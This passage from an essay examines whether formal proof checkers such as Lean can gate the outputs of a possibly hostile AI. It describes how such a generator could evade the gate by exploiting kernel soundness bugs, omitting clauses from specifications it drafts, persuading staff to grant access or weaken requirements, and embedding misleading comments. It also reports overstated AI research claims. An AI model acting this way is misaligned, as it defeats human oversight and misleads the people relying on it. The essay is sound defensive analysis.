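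Building codes, for example, depend on this kind of goodwill. Engineers who want a bridge to stand and follow the code nearly always succeed. But the code wasn't written to stop an engineer who wants the bridge to fall and can search through every design it permits. If an AI system proves that its bridge complies, the proof guarantees compliance, but how much that is worth depends on whether the AI wanted the bridge to stand. Decades of safe bridges are evidence that the code works for well-meaning engineers, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a hostile one.

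Developers might try to train the generator not to exploit its freedom, for example by penalizing needlessly complicated outputs. That might well help, but it relies on the training having worked, and the gate was supposed to replace that kind of trust. A simple output can also be harmful because of what it leaves out.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The hospital could close its gap because everything that mattered was in the file, but many of the outputs that people fear from advanced AI would act on bodies, machines and societies. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine operates only with a proof of safety, so it needs a formal definition of a sequence that is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds likens this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and adds that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown.

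Hatfield-Dodds isn't against verification. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing programs against general properties, which he says about a million developers use. But he sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, to the program that implements it, and to the reality the program runs in. He argues that with a world model and a verifier, "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and examining them directly. He also objects that neural networks are far too large to verify, but a proof gate avoids that problem because it checks only the output.

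Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make the landing fail, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. Dickson expects proofs about the physical world to cover only rough approximations of it, over short periods, and he doubts that anybody could collect enough data about the starting conditions.

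*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the framework's proponents, answers both critics. It concedes that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature of exactly 43 degrees will usually be wrong, but one that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 may always be right. The idea is to build a sound overapproximation, which is a model that leaves open whatever its builders don't know, so that the real behaviour is always among those it permits. If a proof shows that none of the permitted behaviours is harmful, then the real one isn't harmful either, and the proof doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions.

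The post cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. The post acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, which is weaker than evidence that people can make them sound.

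Dickson also accused proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach needs only a limit on the probability of failure. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a capable controller runs the system while a more conservative one stands by. The verifier must show only that the backup could still return the system to safety, so the proof may need to cover only a short period, just a couple of steps. A monitor compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree.

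These replies are most convincing for machines with a few measurable quantities, such as pumps and trains. With DNA, biologists often don't know which quantities matter. A sound model would have to allow that almost any unfamiliar sequence might be harmful, so the gate would refuse almost everything. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models that still rule something out. The commenter liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless if people had a real guarantee. That second complaint seems unfair, because a guarantee that depends on a model holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can help check that.

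A hostile generator makes the monitor less useful, however, because it can look for a plan that causes harm no sensor measures. It can also choose a plan because the model is wrong about it. For such a plan, the error rate ε in the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues could be far too low if engineers estimated it from ordinary operation.

Specifying less can make a proof easier. The synthesis machine could accept only sequences that a biosafety committee has signed, and a proof could establish that it never makes an unsigned one, without anyone having to model a human body. But the committee would be deciding which sequences are safe, and if an AI system designed them, the committee would be judging the AI's work without a proof of safety.

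Omohundro describes the similarly limited aim of designing systems so that "adversaries in a specified class" provably can't violate specified criteria, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. Software suits this aim best. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, advocates using neural networks to write formally verified code rather than deploying the networks directly. He reports success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and his team is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. These rates measure how often code passes verification, and code can pass even when its specification misses something users care about.

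Human psychology is probably the hardest case. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The critic also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if such AIs were limited to tasks where people can "formally verify soundness and uniqueness". The second question is a good one because uniqueness removed the generator's freedom in the hospital example. Stable sorting has only one correct output, but most design work usually has many acceptable ones.

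### Who writes the specification

So far, people have written the specification themselves. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, warns that even the trusted statement that a tool like Comparator checks against may be wrong. Writing specifications is slow, so people will want AI systems to help, as they already do in mathematics. According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated about a million competition problems into formal statements for its training. A tired engineer might forget the requirement about ties for reasons unrelated to the generator's aims, but a hostile generator that drafts the specification can deliberately omit the requirement that would get in its way and later submit a flawless proof. Reviewers may not notice the omission. The mathematician Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, considers it very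 hard for an average referee to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper, even when the author is cooperative. A second AI system can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language so that people can compare the two, as OpenAI's Codex did in the lecture's case study, but this offers little protection if the second system shares the first one's aims.

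## Faults in the checker and in the software beneath it

Even if the hospital gets its specification right, the gate still depends on the checker, which is a program and can have bugs. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of something false. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper about a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, explains that somebody can exploit such a bug to get Lean's kernel to certify a proof of False. False is Lean's name for a statement that should never be provable.

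### Why one proof of False is enough

Any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both "this list is empty" and "this list is not empty". The first implies "this list is empty or this program is safe", since an "or" statement is true if either half is. The second rules out the list being empty, which leaves "this program is safe". The same steps work for every program because none of them depends on what the program does.

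A generator that has one proof of False can therefore get any output released by adding a line to that proof, however strict the specification. This is worse than a loose specification, which still limits a hostile generator to outputs that meet it.

If their authors were honest, nearly all the other proofs the checker accepted will be valid. But the checker's approval no longer shows which ones are, so people again have to judge a proof by who wrote it.

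People who write proofs in good faith rarely run into a soundness bug. Carneiro explains that testing mostly helps with faults that occur often and do little damage, whereas soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places the developer didn't test because they never thought of the error. People could use a checker with such a bug for decades without seeing any sign of trouble.

Those decades would be poor evidence about a proof author who is looking for a fault. Such an author can read the kernel's source code, notice that a check is missing, and write a proof that exploits the gap. The kernel is small enough for one person to review, but its small size also makes this search easier.

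Lean's front end also keeps honest users from noticing some kernel faults. It turns what people type into the expressions that the kernel checks, and it rejects many malformed expressions first. But Lean allows metaprograms, programs that construct other Lean code, and a metaprogram can pass an expression straight to the kernel, which then has to catch every error by itself.

### What people found when they searched

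Machine Logic's July 2026 blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3. Lean 4's developers then extended the kernel to make it faster, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

Even so, people found very few bugs for years. That changed in 2026, when AI models became really good at finding them, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, in other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants.

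In one early search, in March 2026, the researcher Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. It also found two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and one in Carneiro's lean4lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel, though one turned up there soon afterward. The model had more expert help with some of these systems than with others, so the counts don't show which checker is safest.

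On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check one kind of definition for variables that nothing in the definition introduces. A malicious metaprogram could use the gap to get any theorem accepted, but it had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have more direct ways to do that. The bug didn't affect people who used Comparator, which keeps submissions in a sandbox.

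### The Collatz "disproof"

The next bug did affect them. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will always reach 1 eventually.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it, but the proof was bogus. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

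The missing check concerned inductive types, which define new kinds of data in Lean, such as lists and trees. When a definition nests one such type inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle the nesting. In some cases, part of the original definition was missing from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked that part. The front end does check it, so ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug. The postmortem describes the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

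nanoda did check that part, but the old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts a field from a record, the expression names the type of the record, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof contained an expression that fell into both gaps: Lean's kernel never looked at it, and the old nanoda looked at it and wrongly approved. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

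*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post by two specialists, Max and Thomas, says Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to publicize his company, which uses a rival checker called Candle. He wasn't trying to fool anybody for long, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The episode is still bad news for proof gates, because it shows that a person with an AI assistant could get a false theorem past two separately written checkers.

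### More bugs in August and September

Lean's developers then searched the kernel for similar gaps. The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, including the two from July. Two of the five affected Comparator users who didn't also run an external checker such as nanoda.

OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported three more, which he found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, explains what went wrong in each:

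- *Remembered comparisons.* The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. To save time, it remembered pairs it had found equal and chained them together, so its answer to one question could depend on which questions came before.
- *Undecided cases.* The kernel sometimes has to test whether an expression is a proposition (a statement) or a piece of data. When the test got stuck, it answered "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the proof, and this switched off a safeguard.
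- *An overflowing counter.* This bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts how many references there are to each object, and the counter could overflow, which corrupted the object.

All three faults require a deliberately constructed input. According to the release notes, they matter when checking proofs from an untrusted source, but not for people who only compile their own work. They therefore matter for a proof gate, which exists to check such proofs.

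This string of fixes mostly reflects how hard people were looking for bugs, and doesn't prove that Lean's kernel is unusually bad. Each fix improves the kernel, but nobody can tell from a list of repaired bugs how many remain, and a single remaining bug would be enough for a hostile generator.

### Several checkers are better than one

Lean's developers have long recommended checking important proofs with more than one program, in the hope that a bug in one checker won't be in the others.

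Using several checkers works extremely well against accidental errors. If three checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand of some collection of bad proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept only about one in a billion. But those odds assume that the author doesn't choose a proof with the checkers' bugs in mind. A hostile author needs to find only one bug in each checker and a single proof that triggers them all. If each checker has a 50% chance of containing a bug the author can find, independently of the others, all three will contain one with probability 1/8. That is a real improvement on 1/2, and combining the bugs may be impossible, but 1/8 is still far higher than one in a billion.

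The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that, because of the nature of a kernel bug, people could write proofs that exploited both it and an unrelated bug in an external checker. The Collatz proof shows that such bugs can be combined.

Checkers can also have bugs in common. The part of lean4lean that handles inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code, so it inherited the Collatz bug. nanoda is a separate program, yet it accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel in one of the September cases. The bugs of July and September sorted the checkers like this:

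| What was wrong | Lean's official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type (Collatz) | Accepted a false proof | Didn't have the bug, but an old version accepted the proof through another one | Had the same bug |
| Remembered comparisons | Accepted a false proof | Rejected it | Not reported |
| Undecided cases | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it too | Believed not to have the bug |
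| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Accepted a false proof | Unaffected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Uses Lean's runtime |

Every checker in the table has had faults, but somebody running current versions of all three might well have caught the false proofs in the first three rows. Current versions matter because a hostile generator can read about a bug once it is public, and can use it to get a false proof past a gate that still runs last month's nanoda.

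The number of checkers has grown quickly. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, had 36 of them in late November 2026, written in languages that include Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It runs each on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean now reject all 97, while nine of the other checkers, many of them experiments, still accept between one and six. These scores are useful to people who write checkers, but they have the weakness Carneiro identified in testing generally, which is that the suite can only contain kinds of bad proof that somebody has already thought of.

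Running many checkers takes little compute. The fastest in the arena checks Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. A gate could require a dozen checkers to agree. It would then block a valid proof whenever one of them failed to verify it, but that is safer than accepting an invalid one.

People can also recheck old proofs after each fix. In mathematics, this repairs most of the damage, because mathematicians can withdraw a theorem that fails the new check. It helps much less with a program that has been running a power station since the first check, because rechecking can't undo any harm the program has already caused.

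### Comparing the statement, and checking a file that can't run code

A dishonest submission can pass without exploiting the kernel if it changes the theorem. *The Equational Theories Project* notes that some AI tools that work inside a code editor may rewrite a theorem's statement or the definitions it uses. Comparator's trusted Challenge file guards against this.

*AXLE* (2026) describes another tool that does this, built to check AI-generated proofs in bulk. It rejects a submission that proves a weaker or reworded theorem, or that uses any axiom beyond three standard ones. To keep it fast, its developers assume that everything already loaded into Lean went through the kernel in the normal way. A metaprogram can break this assumption by inserting declarations that the kernel never checked, and AXLE doesn't defend against that. According to the paper, this rarely matters for typical AI-generated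 proofs. That may well be true, and it makes AXLE a sensible tool for filtering out mistakes. But a proof gate is also supposed to stop an AI that is trying to get a bad proof accepted, which isn't the typical case.

Comparator is slower but closes this gap. It runs the submission inside the sandbox, then exports the resulting declarations and the expressions that make them up to a file that contains no instructions to execute. Metaprograms can run any code inside the sandbox, but only this exported data leaves it. A kernel outside the sandbox then checks everything in the file, treating none of it as already proven.

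Exporting the proof protects against only one of the two bugs from July. The bug in 4.32.1 required a malicious metaprogram to run alongside the kernel, which exporting prevents. The Collatz bug was in how the kernel handled an expression, and the exported proof still contains that expression. Exporting turns a submission into inert data and so removes a whole class of attacks, but the kernel still has to check that data correctly. The sandbox also has to be secure, and Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, would like to see a verified sandbox.

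If a false proof gets through all of this, people may still notice it. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on the question. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result passes Comparator and nobody discovers that it's flawed for at least 48 hours, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers have spent time on it. Both expect more soundness bugs, but Thomas is betting against Max because he thinks tricks of this kind are brittle. In the Collatz proof, for instance, writing the malformed definition out as ordinary source code and reading it back in immediately produces an error. People can inspect an exported proof in many such ways without running any of the attacker's code.

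Thomas makes a good case, though he worries about a small trick inside a huge proof. Some AI-written proofs are now huge, such as Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. His defence also relies on skilled people becoming suspicious and having time to look, as they usually do when somebody claims to have settled a famous conjecture. Nobody will look that closely at the four-hundredth software update of the week, and an automatic gate releases its outputs without a 48-hour delay.

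### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner thinks the real fix is a verified checker, one proved never to accept a false statement. Carneiro has been working towards one for years with lean4lean, and attempting the proof has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. His published proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. Breitner mentions rumours that an AI has now completed the missing theory, but nobody has published it.

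Breitner didn't want to wait, so in July 2026 he tried something less ambitious than proving a checker correct. He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it translated Lean's expressions into set theory. Whenever the checker replaced one expression with another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. This wouldn't establish anything about the checker in general, but every proof it accepted would come with a second proof in a simpler system. After a few weeks, the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

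He then created con-leche, a fully verified checker. It is also practical, checking Mathlib in the arena in about half the processor time that the official kernel needs. It returns "declined" for a few of the arena's tests, both valid and invalid, and a gate can safely treat that as a rejection. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community relied on con-leche and another verified checker, con-ron, when it examined an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026.

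Adding a verified checker reduces a hostile generator's chance of success more than adding another unverified one does. The generator can defeat unverified checkers if it finds a bug that their developers overlooked. If the proof of a checker's correctness is right, the code that the proof covers contains no such bug to find, however long the generator searches.

The proof about the checker still has to assume that Lean's logical rules are consistent, because a checker could apply them flawlessly even if they contained a contradiction. Gödel proved that no consistent system of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this result to safety proofs. A stronger system can prove that Lean's rules are consistent, but proving that system consistent requires a still stronger one, and so on without end.

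Carneiro showed that the rules of an earlier version of Lean are consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding certain infinite sets, which are too large for the standard axioms to prove they exist. His argument doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, which has new features. So anyone who uses a verified checker is relying on an unproved assumption about mathematics. That assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that several thousand lines of C++ contain no mistakes, because mathematicians have spent about a century looking for contradictions in the foundations of set theory.

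Most safety claims also need only a weaker version of this assumption, that the system is consistent. In general, people must assume that the system proves only true statements, because even a consistent system can prove a false theorem. But suppose the theorem says that a program never makes a forbidden memory access, on any input, after any number of steps. If it were false, the program would make a forbidden access in some particular run. The system could prove this by following the run step by step, so it would have proved both the theorem and its opposite, and would be inconsistent.

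### What runs underneath the proof

A perfect checker would establish that a theorem about a program is true, but the user also needs the program to behave on a real computer as the theorem describes. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that mathematics doesn't have this second requirement, because a mathematician who wants a theorem has nothing to deploy.

Gopinathan, who reported the Collatz bug, had already explored the gap in lean-zip, Morrison's verified Lean version of zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment, which used fuzzing (testing software with enormous numbers of strange inputs). Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19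 hours and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

- lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files, believed whatever size a header claimed and tried to reserve that much memory. A tiny file could therefore crash the program. The developers had proved nothing about the parser, so no theorem was wrong.
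- Lean's runtime had a more serious fault. When a program asked for memory, the runtime added a few bytes for its own use but didn't check whether the total was too large for the computer to represent. For an enormous request, the total wrapped around to a small number, and the program then wrote past the end of a tiny block of memory. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it isn't all due to the theorems. The agent credited Lean's type system, which protects Lean code from many memory errors even when nothing has been proved about it. We can learn more about proof gates from the two faults. The archive parser lacked a specification. The runtime fault is worse, because even a perfect specification of lean-zip would not have prevented it. A hostile generator that knew about such a fault could write a program that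 provably met its specification but triggered the fault when it ran.

The security company Trail of Bits found a similar problem while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, this time in a basic Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the function had two versions that were supposed to match: the logical definition that proofs refer to and the compiled code that runs. When asked for a piece from far beyond the end of the string, the logical version returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire string.

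Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. With that option on, Trail of Bits proved that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, then used the contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem in the function involved about three hours after the report, and fixed the mismatch between the compiled code and Lean's logic five days later.

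The kernel worked correctly here. Using the option adds an extra axiom to the proof, and Lean lists that axiom when a user checks what the theorem depends on, so a gate that permits only the standard axioms would have rejected this proof. But rejecting the axiom doesn't fully solve the problem for a gate that releases programs. Suppose a generator writes a program that uses the string function and proves something about it with no extra axiom. The theorem is true of the function's logical version, but the user runs the compiled version, so wherever the two differ, the program can do something the theorem rules out.

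Lean contains many such pairs, and the evidence that some of them match comes from testing. For example, when Lean's developers gave floating-point numbers a logical definition in August 2026, they compared it with the compiled arithmetic on a large set of test cases. Such testing is the right thing to do and will catch most accidental mismatches, but a generator searching for a mismatch can try inputs that the tests didn't cover.

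The checkers run on this same software. The overflowing counter that led to a proof of False was in the runtime, not in the kernel. Lean also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers. The September release requires a recent version of GMP because older ones have bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results. People who read every line of the kernel would have found neither problem. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime avoid the counter bug, which is a good reason to have checkers in several languages.

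The checker also depends on the chip it runs on. Max cites the Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory, as a reason to doubt that anybody can guarantee security. One flipped bit could turn a checker's rejection into an acceptance, and a proof about the checker's source code assumes that this doesn't happen. Exporting the proof to an inert file makes such an attack much harder, because the generator can't run its own code next to the checker. But the generator still has some influence, since the file's contents determine what the checker computes and which parts of memory it uses. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a Lean checker.

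Thomas hopes that computers already vary enough that no single hardware exploit would work on everyone's machine. A gate can use this variety by running its checks on several kinds of chip and releasing an output only if the results all agree. But the released program will run on whatever chip its user has.

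## What gets out beside the checked output: text for human readers and the generator's own actions

Suppose the hospital has a tight specification, sound checkers and a chip that works properly. Its sorting program arrives with a valid proof and a page of text in which the generator explains how the program works, advises staff to install it with administrator rights, and suggests that they next ask for software to manage the patient database. The proof doesn't cover any of this text, but the staff will probably act on it because they can't read the proof.

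The delivery is a pair (*y*, *t*), where *y* is the program and *t* is everything delivered with it that the checker ignores. The proof establishes that *y* meets the specification *S*. If the gate releases (*y*, *t*), it would also have released (*y*, *t*′) for any other text *t*′, so its verdict carries no information about *t*. Even if *S* allowed only one program, the generator could still choose every word of *t*.

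Part of *t* is inside the file that the checker approves. Lean doesn't check comments or whether a theorem's name matches what it states. A generator could prove that the program keeps appointments in date order, call the theorem "no_patient_data_leaks", and add a comment that the program is safe to connect to the internet. An engineer who sees that Lean accepted the file may believe the comment too.

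### The Yang–Mills announcement

A description can gain authority from a checked proof even when the AI has no bad intent. The best example is OpenAI's announcement on 26 October 2026 that one of its unreleased models had produced a "mathematically rigorous existence proof" of several theories in particle physics (quoted in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*). The theories included quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity.

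As a smaller part of the work, OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory is a relative of QCD without quarks. Physicists already use such theories to make extremely accurate predictions, but they rely on approximations. Proving that the theory exists means showing that its equations define a consistent mathematical object without those approximations.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes more of the announcement in a blog post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The model wrote a proof for Yang–Mills in ordinary language on 9 September and one for QCD on 18 September. OpenAI finished a Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October and reports no other Lean version in the passage Woit quotes. So OpenAI announced a formal proof of its most modest claim alongside much grander claims.

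OpenAI asked five physicists, chaired by David Gross, to examine the material before anyone else saw it. The physicists explained in their second statement, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, which is around a million lines long according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also had the model's 1,147-page explanation, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

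Lean had checked the proof, so the physicists didn't need to understand it. They only had to judge the theorem's statement, which is how a proof gate should work. But in their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

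A commenter on *Secret Unified Physics Slop* had anticipated this problem. Mathematicians say that a quantum theory exists when they find something that satisfies a certain list of axioms, but many theories might satisfy them. Someone could start from the Yang–Mills equations and, after a long construction, get a theory in which particles never interact. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks that would rule this out. The model's construction was better than the theorem OpenAI had offered as evidence for it, but nobody could have known that from the first theorem and the fact that it passed Lean's check.

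### What the critics dispute

The official wording of the prize problem, given in Douglas (2004), *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, asks for a proof that the quantum theory "exists and has a mass gap". A mass gap means that the lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed only existence. Woit considered it deceptive not to mention the mass gap, which he called the hard part, though a commenter replied that existence had also eluded mathematicians for decades.

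After the committee released the rest of the material, Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, called it "simply untrue" that the proof solves even half of the prize problem. His objection is about the word "exists". Mathematicians approximate Yang–Mills theory by replacing continuous space and time with a finite grid in a box. They then make the grid finer and the box larger, hoping that the predictions settle down. A compactness argument shows that the predictions stay within bounds, so some selection of the approximations must settle down, but a different selection might settle on something else. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays within bounds but never settles, although taking every other term gives either all 0s or all 1s.

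Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem excludes existence proofs by compactness unless other arguments establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit thinks this excludes OpenAI's proof. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper that accompanies the proof acknowledges that it doesn't show that the limit for an infinitely large box is unique.

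Mint reports that the committee, which includes Jaffe, judged that the proof solves the first half of the problem. Witten told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone". Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description of the problem, and they seem to think better of the result than Woit does, though Witten's remark doesn't necessarily mean he thinks it merits half the prize. Lean can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what to call the theorem, not about whether it has a proof.

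The Standard Model claim is much harder to defend. The material behind it describes SU(5), a theory that treats the three forces of the Standard Model as one. Woit points out that OpenAI's version contains no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, and no account of how the single force splits into the ones we observe. He concludes that it has nothing to do with the Standard Model, and calls OpenAI's description "simply fraudulent". Fraud requires intent, which he infers from the mismatch, but the mismatch is serious even without it. Douglas and colleagues, who released the material, marked each item as unassessed and wrote that the release was "not an endorsement".

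By then the description had circulated for a month without the thing it described. The web page for the committee's first statement, KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, repeats the phrase about "completions of the Standard Model" in its summary, and KITP is Gross's own institute. Mint's headline exaggerated more, and in a different way, since experiments had led physicists to trust the theory long before October.

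### Other things a proof can't vouch for

The explanation of a proof can be wrong, as well as the claim. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion as both a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

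That may well be right, and it would be good news about the theorem. It would also mean that the mathematicians who spent September working through the paper were studying an argument Lean had never checked. The Lean proof gave them reason to believe the paper was worth the effort.

A proof also doesn't establish that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE reports that the model had found existing papers, and that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the database of Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The claim would have been just as wrong if GPT-5 had supplied formal proofs of all ten and a checker had accepted them. The Yang–Mills submission had a milder version of this fault, because it didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on.

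Even the words "formal proof" can mislead, because physicists and mathematicians also call a careful argument on paper formal, and no kernel checks those. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had produced "a formal proof" of a formula in theoretical physics. OpenAI hadn't named the language, so Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, asked other Lean users what this meant and said he suspected Lean.

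### Why the text works on people

Bad writing used to help experts spot bad mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasize the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said, because AI-written arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. Tao thinks that making AI systems write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of this problem. But verification covers only the proof, so the English note that comes with it can still look convincing when it is false.

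AI systems can also get people to act. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results may not carry over to an engineer reading a technical note. She might be harder to persuade than a donor because she knows the subject, or easier because a proof has just passed and she is less careful.

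A hostile generator may not need to persuade people of much. The sorting program can do little harm if it can reach only the appointment list, but the generator has to persuade just one administrator to give the program wider access. The generator can also try to get the specification weakened. Suppose it submits nothing for a week, then says that the clause about tied records makes the proof impractical and that it could deliver today if the hospital dropped the clause. A manager with a deadline might agree. The next proof would be valid, but the program could leak test results through the order of tied records.

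An honest generator might send the same message because the clause really was causing trouble. The manager can't tell from the message whether the generator is honest, so she again has to judge its motives.

### Taking the text away

The hospital could delete *t*. A small program can strip out the comments, replace every name the generator chose with *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and run the checker again on the result. The gate could replace the generator's note with a standard form, written entirely by people in advance, that lists the specification, the axioms and the version of each checker.

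Removing descriptive names and comments does little harm if nobody reads the code. But programmers who have to repair it a year later depend on them, and they would have to work through thousands of lines with variables named *x*₁ and *x*₂. They could have another AI system write new comments, but no checker would have verified those either.

In mathematics and physics, the text is often what people wanted. If only a verdict had been released, as with Alice's one-bit box, physicists would have learned only that the committee's formal statement has a proof. Witten thinks even the full result is unlikely to change how physicists work. Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, regards the proof as certainty without clarity, according to Head Topics, and for physicists the understanding is the real result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London,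 is less concerned. He told Live Science it's "fine" that no single person understands some existing papers with 20 authors.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the output but have people who haven't seen the generator's explanation read the formal statement and its definitions, then write in ordinary language what the theorem establishes. Two people could do this separately and compare their versions. Somebody who read only the SU(5) definitions would presumably have noticed that there was no Higgs field, and would not have got the words "Standard Model" from a press release.

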